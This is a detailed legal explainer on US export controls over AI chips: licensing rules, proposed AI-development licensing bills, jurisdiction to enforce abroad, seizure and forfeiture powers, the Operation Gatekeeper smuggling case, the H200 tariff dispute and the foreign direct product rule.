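# Who may lawfully stop AI chips: seizure powers, export controls abroad, and the limits of enforcement over computing power

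## What the chip controls cover and who counts as unlicensed

Export controls on AI chips are laws that forbid sending the most powerful computer processors to certain countries or customers without a government's permission. The United States claims the widest reach for its controls. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), design most of these processors, factories in Taiwan make them, and data centres around the world run them, so American rules can apply to a chip that has never been in America. Some shipments go to buyers for whom no permission exists, and who may stop a shipment depends partly on where it is. An American customs officer can open a crate in Los Angeles but cannot open one in Kuala Lumpur on her own authority. International law sets different limits on how far a country's rules reach and where its officers may act.

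### The chips and the reasons for controlling them

An AI chip is a processor that is powerful enough to train or run large AI models and is listed for export control, whether it is shipped alone or inside a server. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the American list identifies these chips by two measures, total processing performance and performance density.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each value it works on. Multiplying by bit length accounts for chips doing more operations per second when the values are shorter. A chip that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a calculation that about 750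 Nvidia H100s or H200s total 12 million TPP, or about 16,000 each. The October 2023 rules set the main threshold at 4,800, with a lower threshold for chips with high performance density, meaning a lot of computing in a small area of silicon.

States control these chips because they are dual-use, meaning the same hardware can serve a drug company or a weapons laboratory. The chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which targets exports that could contribute significantly to another country's military potential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the controls, says in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that they are meant to hinder China's military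 modernisation.

Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises the industry, describes the controls more broadly in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), as an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for frontier AI, both military and civilian. The rules fit this broader description better, since they depend largely on where a company has its headquarters and so cover a Beijing developer even if it has no military customers.

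### How a licence works

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular export, re-export or in-country transfer of a controlled item. A re-export moves the item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within one foreign country. ECRA covers all three, whether the person responsible is American or foreign. BIS implements ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover many chips made abroad with American technology under the foreign direct product rule.

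Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. AI chips have their own entry, 3A090.a, on the Commerce Control List. BIS sets the rules for destinations by country group. Legal 500 counts about 40 countries to which any AI chip needed a licence before November 2026, and about 45 since.

A sale can need a licence because of the end user, wherever the chips are going. Sales to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to one of its subsidiaries, need a licence even if the delivery address is in Frankfurt. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named foreign parties whose purchases need licences. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and six other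 companies in Southeast Asia to the list. A sale can also need a licence because of the end use, which is what the buyer will do with the goods. Since November 2026, the uses that need a licence have included renting out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Exporters can still ship chips that require a licence if BIS grants one. Whether it does depends largely on the review policy it sets for that kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, an application is unlikely to succeed, and some lawyers regard this policy as a ban in practice. Case-by-case review carries no such presumption. BIS presumes approval for most shipments to the United Arab Emirates.

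BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the licensing policy for some chips sold to China without changing the list of controlled chips. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China under a presumption of denial. It then moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States test them first. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and they incur a 25% import tariff on entry. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether that tariff is compatible with ECRA, which forbids fees in connection with licence applications.

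Each licence covers a particular transaction, so a company such as Tencent may be approved to buy one consignment of chips and have no right to the next. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records showing that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China.

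### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the first of the present controls on 7 October 2022, with a China-wide licence requirement for advanced chips. The limits covered both computing power and the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia responded by making versions with slower links for the Chinese market. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023 with two rules, one for advanced computing chips and one for chipmaking equipment, which it later revised and clarified. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) describes the two rules as an attempt to close loopholes, keeping the China-wide requirement and extending the controls to more chips and more countries.

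The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and it put controls on certain model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives the effective date as 13 January 2025 and the general compliance date as 15 May. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

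The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster notes that nobody could be sure which parts of it still applied. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, and The Vanguard USA quotes the agency as saying then that the rule "has never been enforced". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rescission removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which matters for chips made abroad.

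The controls now in force rest mainly on the rules of 2022 and 2023 and on four later ones:

- BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024)
- BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025)
- the change in licence review of January 2026
- *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, of November 2026, with which BIS (2026) means to stop buyers from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries

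### Two meanings of "unlicensed"

Under current law, an unlicensed developer is an AI developer for whom a required export licence is missing. The missing licence blocks the developer's access to particular chips but has no bearing on whether it may build AI.

Under some proposals, "unlicensed" would instead describe a developer without government permission to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a version of this to a US Senate committee in May 2023, suggesting an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability. Such a licence would bind a company in San Francisco as much as one in Shenzhen, and a government could enforce it by taking away chips that the company had bought legally.

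The United States has no federal licence to develop AI. The bill most likely to be mistaken for creating one is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July 2026, because it contains a licensing scheme. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction as H.R. 9925 and its referral to committee on 23 July. Section 5(c) of the introduced text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that would assess the largest developers.

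Large frontier developers would have to register. Section 4(k) would forbid them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) without a current disclosure statement on file and a fee paid. This is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the subsection gives the official in charge no ground for rejecting a complete one. Failure to file would cost $10,000 a day.

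The bill's stronger power is in section 8, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Unlike a licence applicant, who has to persuade the government before starting, the developer may start, and the government has to justify intervening.

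Trahan was reworking the bill in November. Lau and colleagues, relying on reporting by Politico, mention weaker pre-emption of state laws, wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. They don't mention a developer licence, but their account is weaker evidence than the text of a draft would be, and a licence could still be added before a vote.

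Other American proposals also favour a power to stop over a permission to begin:

- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports a Senate draft with the power its title describes.
- Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) recounts.
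- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went somewhat further on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists among his proposals a compulsory risk assessment before training starts.

Two bills, S. 5493 from Senator Bernie Sanders and H.R. 10538 from Representative Greg Casar, come closest to proposing a developer licence. They would impose a pause on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal safety and review process is running, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). If that process approved or rejected each new model, it would in effect be a licensing system. Both bills are still in committee.

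Two well-known regimes outside the United States also do not require a licence to train an AI model, though other countries may. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to notify the European Commission. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for certain services offered to the public, but do not cover training for internal use.

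### Making rules, trying cases and using force

International lawyers divide a state's authority into three parts, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* gives the standard definitions. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law, usually in court. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel obedience, usually through police action such as search, seizure and arrest. BIS prescribes when it issues a chip rule, a federal court adjudicates when it tries a smuggler, and a customs officer enforces when she detains a shipment of chips.

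A state may prescribe rules for a fairly wide range of conduct, provided it has a genuine connection with what it regulates. That connection can be its territory, the nationality of the people involved, a substantial effect at home or a threat to its security. Several states can have such a connection with the same shipment, and customary international law has no rule for ranking their claims.

Enforcement is tied much more closely to territory. The classic authority is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested and prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey had no jurisdiction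 over what a Frenchman did aboard a French ship. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

In reaching that result, the Court set out the rule that matters for chips, which is that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. The other state's consent also makes such an act lawful. Turkey had followed the rule because it made the arrest in its own port. The Court left states wide freedom to apply their laws and courts to events abroad, as long as they did not exercise power there. Later treaties reversed the outcome for collisions at sea, but the ban on using force in another state's territory without permission still stands. The United States may therefore have authority to forbid a sale in Malaysia but not to send an officer into a Malaysian warehouse to prevent it.

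### A shipment through Malaysia

An imaginary shipment illustrates the difference. An American company designs AI chips in the class of the H200. A factory in Taiwan makes them, and a manufacturer there builds them into servers. A cargo airline flies the servers to a free zone in Malaysia, where goods can be stored or sold before import duty is due. Lorries then take them to a data centre elsewhere in the country, run by a Malaysian company with no American or Chinese parent. The company keeps the servers and rents out the capacity of several thousand chips, over the network, to an AI developer headquartered in China. Nobody has applied for an export licence, and the servers never enter the United States or China.

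Whether the developer counts as unlicensed depends on the date. Before 19 November 2026, Malaysia was not among the countries for which every AI chip needed a licence, and the operator was not a Chinese company. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that Chinese companies could then rent restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The delivery would ordinarily have needed no licence, although Morrison Foerster warns that BIS now makes contestable claims about the legal status of such arrangements. The same delivery today needs a licence both because of where the chips are going and because of who will use them. Without one, it breaches American law, but once the aircraft has landed, American officers need Malaysia's consent to handle the crates.

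## What all sides accept: a state may seize chips on its own territory

A government may stop a shipment of AI chips in any warehouse, port or airport on its territory, whoever owns the chips and wherever they are going. This follows from the territorial rule in the *Lotus* judgment. Critics of the American controls object to rules that apply to chips abroad, but hardly anyone disputes that an American officer may open a crate in New Jersey. Other governments use the same authority over their exports. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over illegal shipments of Nvidia chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

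The agreed principle does not settle which officials may seize chips, how much suspicion they need, or what the owner can do in response. Several overlapping American statutes address these questions, some of them much older than the chip controls.

### From the warehouse to the aircraft

A sale of AI chips between two companies in the United States ordinarily needs no export licence, but export law begins to matter once somebody plans to send the chips abroad. *Smuggling goods from the United States*, 18 U.S.C. 554, provides up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly or fraudulently exports goods contrary to law, or tries to. It also covers anyone who buys, hides, sells or helps to move the goods beforehand, knowing that someone intends to export them illegally. Section 554 gives officers no power to take the chips, but it allows prosecutors to charge a buyer or a warehouse worker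 who knows of the plan before the chips leave the warehouse.

ECRA's *Enforcement* section, 50 U.S.C. 4820, authorises the Secretary of Commerce to inspect, search, detain and seize controlled items. The same power covers vehicles, ships and aircraft that officials believe are carrying items out of the country in breach of the rules. BIS's Office of Export Enforcement does this work, and its agents may carry firearms, make arrests and run undercover operations.

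Neither ECRA nor 15 CFR 758.7, the regulation on the agents' powers, sets a level of suspicion that agents need before inspecting or detaining a controlled item. In the regulation, BIS claims authority to inspect, search and detain any item that has been exported, is being exported or is about to be exported. Agents may do so at storage facilities and freight forwarders' premises as well as at ports. If they cannot tell what an item is, they may take a sample for laboratory analysis, and must then notify the exporter and the recipient by letter. They may also forbid a carrier to load the goods.

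As the regulation acknowledges, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits these powers by forbidding unreasonable searches and seizures. To search a private warehouse, agents ordinarily need a judge's warrant or a recognised exception, such as an emergency or the consent of whoever controls the building. At the border, which includes international airports such as Newark, they may carry out routine cargo inspections without a warrant or any particular suspicion. Federal appeals courts have applied this border exception to exports as well as imports.

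US Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has its own powers at the port, which ECRA leaves intact. It runs the electronic system in which exporters declare any shipment that needs a licence or is worth $2,500 or more. Its main power to seize chips comes from 19 U.S.C. 1595a, *Aiding unlawful importation*. That section deals mostly with imports, but in 2006 Congress added paragraph (d), which covers exports, in the same Act that created the outbound smuggling offence. Under paragraph (d), the government "shall" seize goods that someone exports or attempts to export contrary to law, along with property used to help the export. It can also pursue the proceeds or value of the goods instead.

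A 1917 statute, 22 U.S.C. 401 (*Illegal exportation of war materials*), overlaps with this one. It covers "other articles" besides arms, so it can apply to chips. It lets the Treasury, whose customs functions have since moved to Homeland Security, seize goods on probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that an illegal export is planned, under way or complete. A 1960 presidential order extended this power to the Attorney General. In 1997 the Secretary of Commerce received a narrower version, which covers goods that someone intends to export or is exporting illegally but does not mention goods that have already left the country.

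*Adding Injury to Insult*, by the training company Learn Export Compliance, reports that customs officers use the 1917 statute mainly for arms and rely on section 1595a(d) for goods under the EAR. Both statutes also cover the vehicle or aircraft involved, but the U.S. Code largely protects common carriers from losing their aircraft under the customs laws because of a customer's cargo.

### Detention, seizure and forfeiture

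A detention is a temporary hold while officers find out what the goods are and whether they may leave. In a seizure, the government takes custody of the goods because it believes the law allows it to keep them. The BIS regulation requires probable cause for a seizure. Only forfeiture makes the government the owner. An agency can complete a forfeiture by itself if the goods are worth no more than $500,000 and nobody files a claim. Otherwise the government has to go to court, where it can either sue for the goods, which requires no conviction, or ask for them as part of a criminal sentence.

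The regulation puts no time limit on detention. Calling a hold a "detention" does not exempt it from the Fourth Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) that officers seize property whenever they meaningfully interfere with someone's possession of it. The owner of detained chips may ask a federal court to order their return or argue that the hold is unconstitutional. The owner usually cannot sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual way to challenge a federal agency, because ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from that act's judicial review provisions.

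Once the government moves towards forfeiture, the owner's rights depend on which statute it uses. ECRA sends forfeitures to the general procedures in title 18, where the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000 gives owners some protection:

- The agency must send notice within 60 days of the seizure.
- The owner then has at least 35 days from the mailing of the notice to file a claim, under oath.
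- After a claim, the government has 90 days to sue, obtain an indictment that covers the goods or give them back.
- In court, the government must show that forfeiture is more likely than not to be justified.
- An owner who did not know of the offence, or who did everything reasonable to stop it on finding out, can keep the goods.

The deadlines for notice and suit apply to cases that begin with the agency. Cases over goods worth more than $500,000 must start in court, where the deadlines do not strictly apply, although the Supreme Court has held that a very long delay can violate due process. One H200 server can cost several hundred thousand dollars, so a shipment of more than a few would exceed the limit.

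The 2000 Act also exempts forfeitures under the customs statutes and the 1917 statute. Under customs procedure, an owner has 20 days from the first published notice to file a claim and must post a bond. In court, the government must show probable cause, and the owner must then prove that the goods should not be forfeited. Innocence is not in itself a defence, but an owner can petition the government to return the goods or reduce the penalty. An innocent company, such as a lender with a claim on the servers, is therefore better off if BIS seizes them under ECRA than if customs officers seize them under section 1595a(d).

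### Operation Gatekeeper

The best-documented use of these powers against AI chips is Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation led by federal prosecutors in the Southern District of Texas. They announced it on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

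US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025). He described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets. The Wire China, citing court documents, reports that a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million in January 2025, and that two days later Hsu paid the same sum to Lenovo as the deposit on a $55.6 million order. Because the delivery was inside the United States, the sale itself did not require an export licence. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) argues that the case raises questions about the role of large companies as well as the enforcing authorities.

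Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes separate charges against two other men. Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company with a Chinese parent, faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiracy to violate ECRA. Under the U.S. Code, this is a crime only if the person acts wilfully. Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, faces up to ten years for conspiracy to smuggle goods. Both men were in custody when the Justice Department announced the charges, which remain allegations unless a court convicts them.

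*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS special agent's affidavit against Yuan, recounts that investigators learned on 10 May 2025 that a New Jersey warehouse held pallets bound for China. An undercover agent visited two days later and saw workers disguising Nvidia products. On 13 May, agents detained the chips and moved them to a warehouse under government control.

The people expecting the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and offered him $1 million for their return. BIS let the negotiation run to learn who was behind the shipment. Yuan allegedly organised six inspectors, who checked the goods on 27 May, and the money arrived in an account the government had set up. When three lorries came for the chips the next morning, BIS agents openly detained everything. The detained goods included 91 baseboards with eight H200s each, and Fox puts their total value at about $30.3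 million.

BIS sent a detention notice on 3 June to a lawyer who had said he represented the owner. According to the affidavit, Yuan and others then discussed what false story about the purchase to tell BIS, and their messages became part of the evidence against him. A smuggler who wants goods back has to explain who bought them and why, and a false explanation can strengthen the case against the smuggler.

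In June, BIS stopped a smaller shipment of 85 A100 chips, worth about $663,000. Agents had followed the chips from Virginia to New Jersey and learned that a freight forwarder had booked them on an 8 June flight from Newark to Taipei via San Francisco. BIS told the forwarder on 6 June that it was detaining the shipment, and opened the boxes four days later. The chips did not need a licence for the declared destination, so the case for stopping them rested on evidence that the papers were false and that the chips were really going to China.

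The affidavit calls both actions detentions and does not cite a seizure statute or mention a search warrant. Those omissions are unsurprising in a document written to justify an arrest, and ECRA and the BIS regulation plainly allow agents to detain controlled chips that someone is about to export. The Justice Department's announcement instead says the government had seized more than $50 million in "Nvidia technologies and cash", although its subheading describes the whole sum as chips. Both New Jersey hauls exceeded $500,000, so the government would need a court case or a criminal forfeiture to take permanent ownership.

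The operation also seized a modest amount compared with the trade it uncovered. Even if the whole $50 million seized had been chips from Hsu's $160 million, about two-thirds of those chips would have got away. The network's earlier shipments had left on false declarations, which agents found when they searched the export filing system in May 2025. Officers may be entitled to inspect every crate, but they need information to pick out the right one, and here much of it came from the warehouse operator and an employee of Yuan's company.

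The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. He faced up to ten years for smuggling and five for the export violation, but he had agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Actual terms can fall far below the maximum. In a separate Californian case, a court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

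### Foreign-made chips that must enter the United States

Operation Gatekeeper concerned chips already in the United States. Many chips never enter the country, because a factory in Taiwan can ship them directly to a buyer elsewhere in Asia. The January 2026 rule changed this for the H200 and similar chips bound for China by requiring an American laboratory to confirm first that they stay within the permitted technical limits.

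While the chips are in the United States for testing, the EAR apply to them wherever they were made, because the regulations cover every item in the country, including goods in transit. BIS therefore does not have to rely on the foreign direct product rule, whose reach other governments may contest. Customs officers can examine the chips when they arrive and again when they leave. If BIS revokes the licence or discovers that the named buyer is a front, it can detain the chips in Los Angeles without asking Taiwan to act.

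Officers could not seize the chips on arrival just because they lacked an export licence. Section 1595a allows seizure of goods that enter without a required import licence, but the H200 rule covers exports. If someone tried to ship the chips to China without the required export licence, officers could seize them under paragraph (d). A separate penalty provision covers importers who misstate the chips' value to reduce the tariff, and it limits when officers may seize the goods.

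The rule affects only companies that apply for licences. It gives officers no extra power over smugglers, who have no reason to send chips to an American laboratory.

### The dispute over the 25% charge

Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect money. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China in return for a 25% payment, and on 14 January 2026 he imposed the charge as an import tariff through Proclamation 11,002. The Congressional Research Service notes media reports that many people see the payment as the real purpose of the American testing requirement. It also describes three legal objections to the charge and how the government might answer them.

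The President relied on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows him to "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging money. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, and contrasted it with section 232, which does. The government can also argue that the tariff encourages companies to avoid it by making chips in the United States. It can add that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs, although the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* may have weakened this argument.

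Opponents reply that a charge for permission to sell to China does not adjust imports. The Commerce Secretary had found that American factories make too few chips for the country's needs. A tariff on chips that enter only for testing and then leave does little to fix that shortage. The administration had also announced the arrangement before he reported. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products and public bodies, so the tariff would seem to cover only chips bound for China or another foreign market.

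ECRA's ban on fees in connection with licence applications is a separate obstacle. Opponents say the ban covers any fee tied to a licence, whichever statute the fee is imposed under, and that the tariff and the new licensing rule appeared within a day of each other as parts of one arrangement. Defenders say an import tariff is not a licence fee, because it might apply to some chips that stay in the United States and would not apply to American-made chips sold to China. No court appears to have interpreted the ban.

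The third objection rests on the Export Clause of the Constitution, which forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any American state. The Supreme Court reads the clause broadly and has struck down taxes on bills of lading for exported goods and on the insurance of export shipments, because they burdened exporting itself. But it has allowed a general income tax on a company that mostly exported, because the tax was the same for everyone.

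The timing helps the government, because it collects the money when the chips enter the country. But most of these chips would never enter if BIS did not require testing before they go to China, so the tariff may fall on goods already in the course of export. The government could try to defend the charge as a user fee, which the clause permits if the amount roughly matches the cost of a service. A charge set as a percentage of the chips' value does not fit that description well, and the administration does not appear to have made the argument.

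All three disputes depend largely on who pays. The charge looks like a genuine tariff if it falls on a substantial range of imports. But the broad exemptions make it more likely that only chips bound for China will incur it, which would weaken the government's case under section 232, ECRA and the Constitution.

A court may never decide the matter, since few people have both a reason and a right to sue. If Nvidia sued and won, it could then lose its export licences. Two of its shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but only for access to its records. Congress could settle the question by amending either statute, though it could not authorise a tax that the Export Clause forbids. A pending bill, H.R. 6875, would generally block licences to export certain chips to China unless Congress approved each one by law. If a court struck down only the tariff, the testing rule could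 remain, and the chips would still have to pass through American customs.

### After the cargo has left

The BIS regulation purports to let agents inspect, detain and seize goods "inside or outside of the United States", but an American regulation cannot supply the consent of the country where the goods are. ECRA, by contrast, requires investigations abroad to be "consistent with applicable law". The 1917 statute lets the President use land or naval forces to prevent illegal exports, but it cannot supply a foreign country's consent for them to act on its soil either.

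A state keeps some powers at home after the goods have left. Customs officers can seize smuggled chips that someone brings back to the United States, or the proceeds of the sale if American authorities can reach them. Prosecutors can also charge an exporter years later. In October 2026 they charged a Californian businessman over servers worth more than $300 million that, according to Tom's Hardware, he had allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. They could have him arrested in California, but that did not bring back the servers.

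While chips are in transit, BIS can try to recall them through the carrier. Under 15 CFR 758.8, *Return or unloading of cargo*, its agents may order a carrier to unload a shipment for inspection, return it to the United States, or leave it at a port on the route under a guarantee that it will not enter any country's commerce without BIS's approval. "Carrier" covers the owner, the agent, the pilot and anyone else in charge of the vehicle, in the United States or abroad, and BIS need only give one of them a copy of the order. A carrier that discovers a violation itself must report it to BIS at once.

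BIS widened this power in November 2020. The previous text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Return or unloading of cargo at direction of BIS*, required reasonable grounds to believe that someone had broken or would break the rules, and covered only exports from the United States. The current text has neither limit, so BIS can issue an order about a flight between two foreign countries.

With an order of this kind, the United States can direct a carrier without sending an officer abroad. Whether the carrier complies depends largely on what it stands to lose. An airline that flies to the United States has good reason to obey, because BIS can fine it or issue a denial order that restricts its access to American goods. A local haulier with no American business has much less to lose. The government of the country where the aircraft lands may also disagree about who controls the cargo.

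In the hypothetical Malaysian shipment, BIS could order the cargo airline to turn back or to hold the servers at the airport. Under the regulation's definition, it could also order the drivers taking the servers to the data centre to stop. It could not use this power once the servers were installed, because no carrier would be transporting them.

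## The view that United States law follows the chip abroad

The US government claims that an AI chip made with American technology stays under American export law wherever it goes and whoever owns it. A Taiwanese manufacturer selling to a Malaysian data centre may therefore need a licence from Washington, even if no American takes part in the sale. The claim covers the power to make rules, not the power to enforce them abroad.

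The practical case for this view is that most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a law that applied only to goods leaving the United States would miss much of the trade. BIS made a similar argument about chipmaking machines in December 2024. It had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-built machines that relied on American technology. The same types of machine already needed a licence if they came from the United States, and BIS saw no reason to treat them differently when they were built abroad. If only the American machines needed a licence, American manufacturers would lose the sale and the Chinese buyer would still get a machine.

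### Four ways an item comes under American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* describes which items are "subject to the EAR". An item can have this status without needing a licence. An American-made office chair in Lisbon is subject to the EAR, but its owner can ordinarily resell it without asking anyone. An item can acquire the status in four ways:

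- It is in the United States, even if it is in a foreign trade zone or only passing through.
- It is of American origin, wherever it is now.
- It comes from a foreign factory but contains more than a minimal share of controlled American parts or software.
- It comes from a foreign factory that used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it, even if it contains no American parts. This is the foreign direct product rule.

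The rule on American content covers a foreign-made item if that content exceeds 25% of the item's value for most destinations, or 10% for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. Only controlled content counts, which broadly means parts that would themselves need a licence to go to the same destination. Suppose a Malaysian company builds a machine worth $400,000 with $60,000 of such parts. The American share is 15%, so the rule covers the machine if it is going to Iran but not to Indonesia. The company has to do the calculation itself and keep a record of its method.

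For some products, any American content is enough for United States law to apply. This is true, for example, of a type of lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, if the buyer will use it to make advanced chips. BIS does not apply this stricter rule when the country of export has put the machine on its own control list. Japan listed such equipment in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

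BIS relies mainly on the foreign direct product rule to control AI chips because neither origin nor content works well as a basis for control. A chip from a Taiwanese factory generally counts as foreign-made even if American engineers designed it. The content rule counts physical parts and bundled software, but not design work or factory equipment.

### The advanced computing rule

A direct product is the immediate result of using a technology or software. The EAR contain several foreign direct product rules, each covering a different combination of products, technologies, and destinations or users. The one written for AI chips, the advanced computing rule (15 CFR 734.9(h)), has a product test and a destination test.

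To meet the product test, an item must be on a list that includes AI chips (entry 3A090), computers containing them (4A090), and the technology for developing or making them. It must also be connected to the United States in one of two ways. Either it is the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as certain chip-design programs, or a factory made it with equipment that is itself a direct product of listed American technology or software.

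The connection through equipment is easy to establish because one "major component" of the factory is enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines that term as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The equipment does not have to come from America, so a testing machine built in Singapore with American technology could bring a Taiwanese chip under the EAR.

BIS concluded in 2024, partly from supply-chain data, that American tools are so common in chip factories that one can presume any chip was made with at least one. That presumption is formally part of newer rules on chipmaking equipment, but a seller of AI chips would struggle to show that its supplier was an exception. Under the advanced computing rule, BIS also presumes that certain advanced logic chips are AI chips designed or marketed for data centres when a chip factory or packaging company wants to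 ship them.

The destination test used to limit the rule considerably. *Government Regulation*, from the business-data company WireScreen, describes a version that covered chips bound for certain groups of countries, and chips bound anywhere else if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 replaced those limits with "any location worldwide", and BIS kept that scope when it rescinded the rule in November 2026. The seller must still know, or have reason to know, where the chip is going, but every destination now qualifies. The buyer's headquarters still affects whether the sale needs a licence.

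A separate part of the test covers chip designs from China. If a company headquartered there designs an AI chip with listed American software and sends the design to a Taiwanese factory to make masks (the templates for printing circuits) or wafers, the design itself can be subject to the EAR.

Companies further down the supply chain may not know how a factory made its chips. BIS publishes a model certificate that suppliers can use to state whether the rules would cover an item, but it is optional and does not replace other checks. BIS can also notify a company individually that an item is covered, and must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. Companies must comply even if BIS has not notified them.

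### Applying the rule to the Malaysian shipment

In the hypothetical Malaysian shipment, the servers come from a manufacturer in Taiwan and never enter the United States. Their American content may exceed 25%, depending on the value of the controlled parts. But the chips and servers are on the list in the advanced computing rule, and the Taiwanese factory almost certainly uses American equipment. Because the rule applies to destinations worldwide, including Malaysia, the servers are subject to the EAR.

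The flight from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore a re-export. If the servers were only stopping in Malaysia on their way to Shenzhen, American law would treat the journey as a re-export to China from the beginning.

The lorry journey from the free zone to the data centre is not necessarily an in-country transfer, because moving an item between buildings does not in itself count as one. BIS gives the example of a chipmaking tool stored in a warehouse before going to the factory that was always meant to use it. By the same reasoning, the lorry journey needs no separate permission if the data-centre operator was already the intended user when the servers left Taiwan. If the operator later sold the servers to another Malaysian company, the sale would be an in-country transfer. A separate dispute about remote access includes the question of whether renting out the servers' capacity also changes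 the user.

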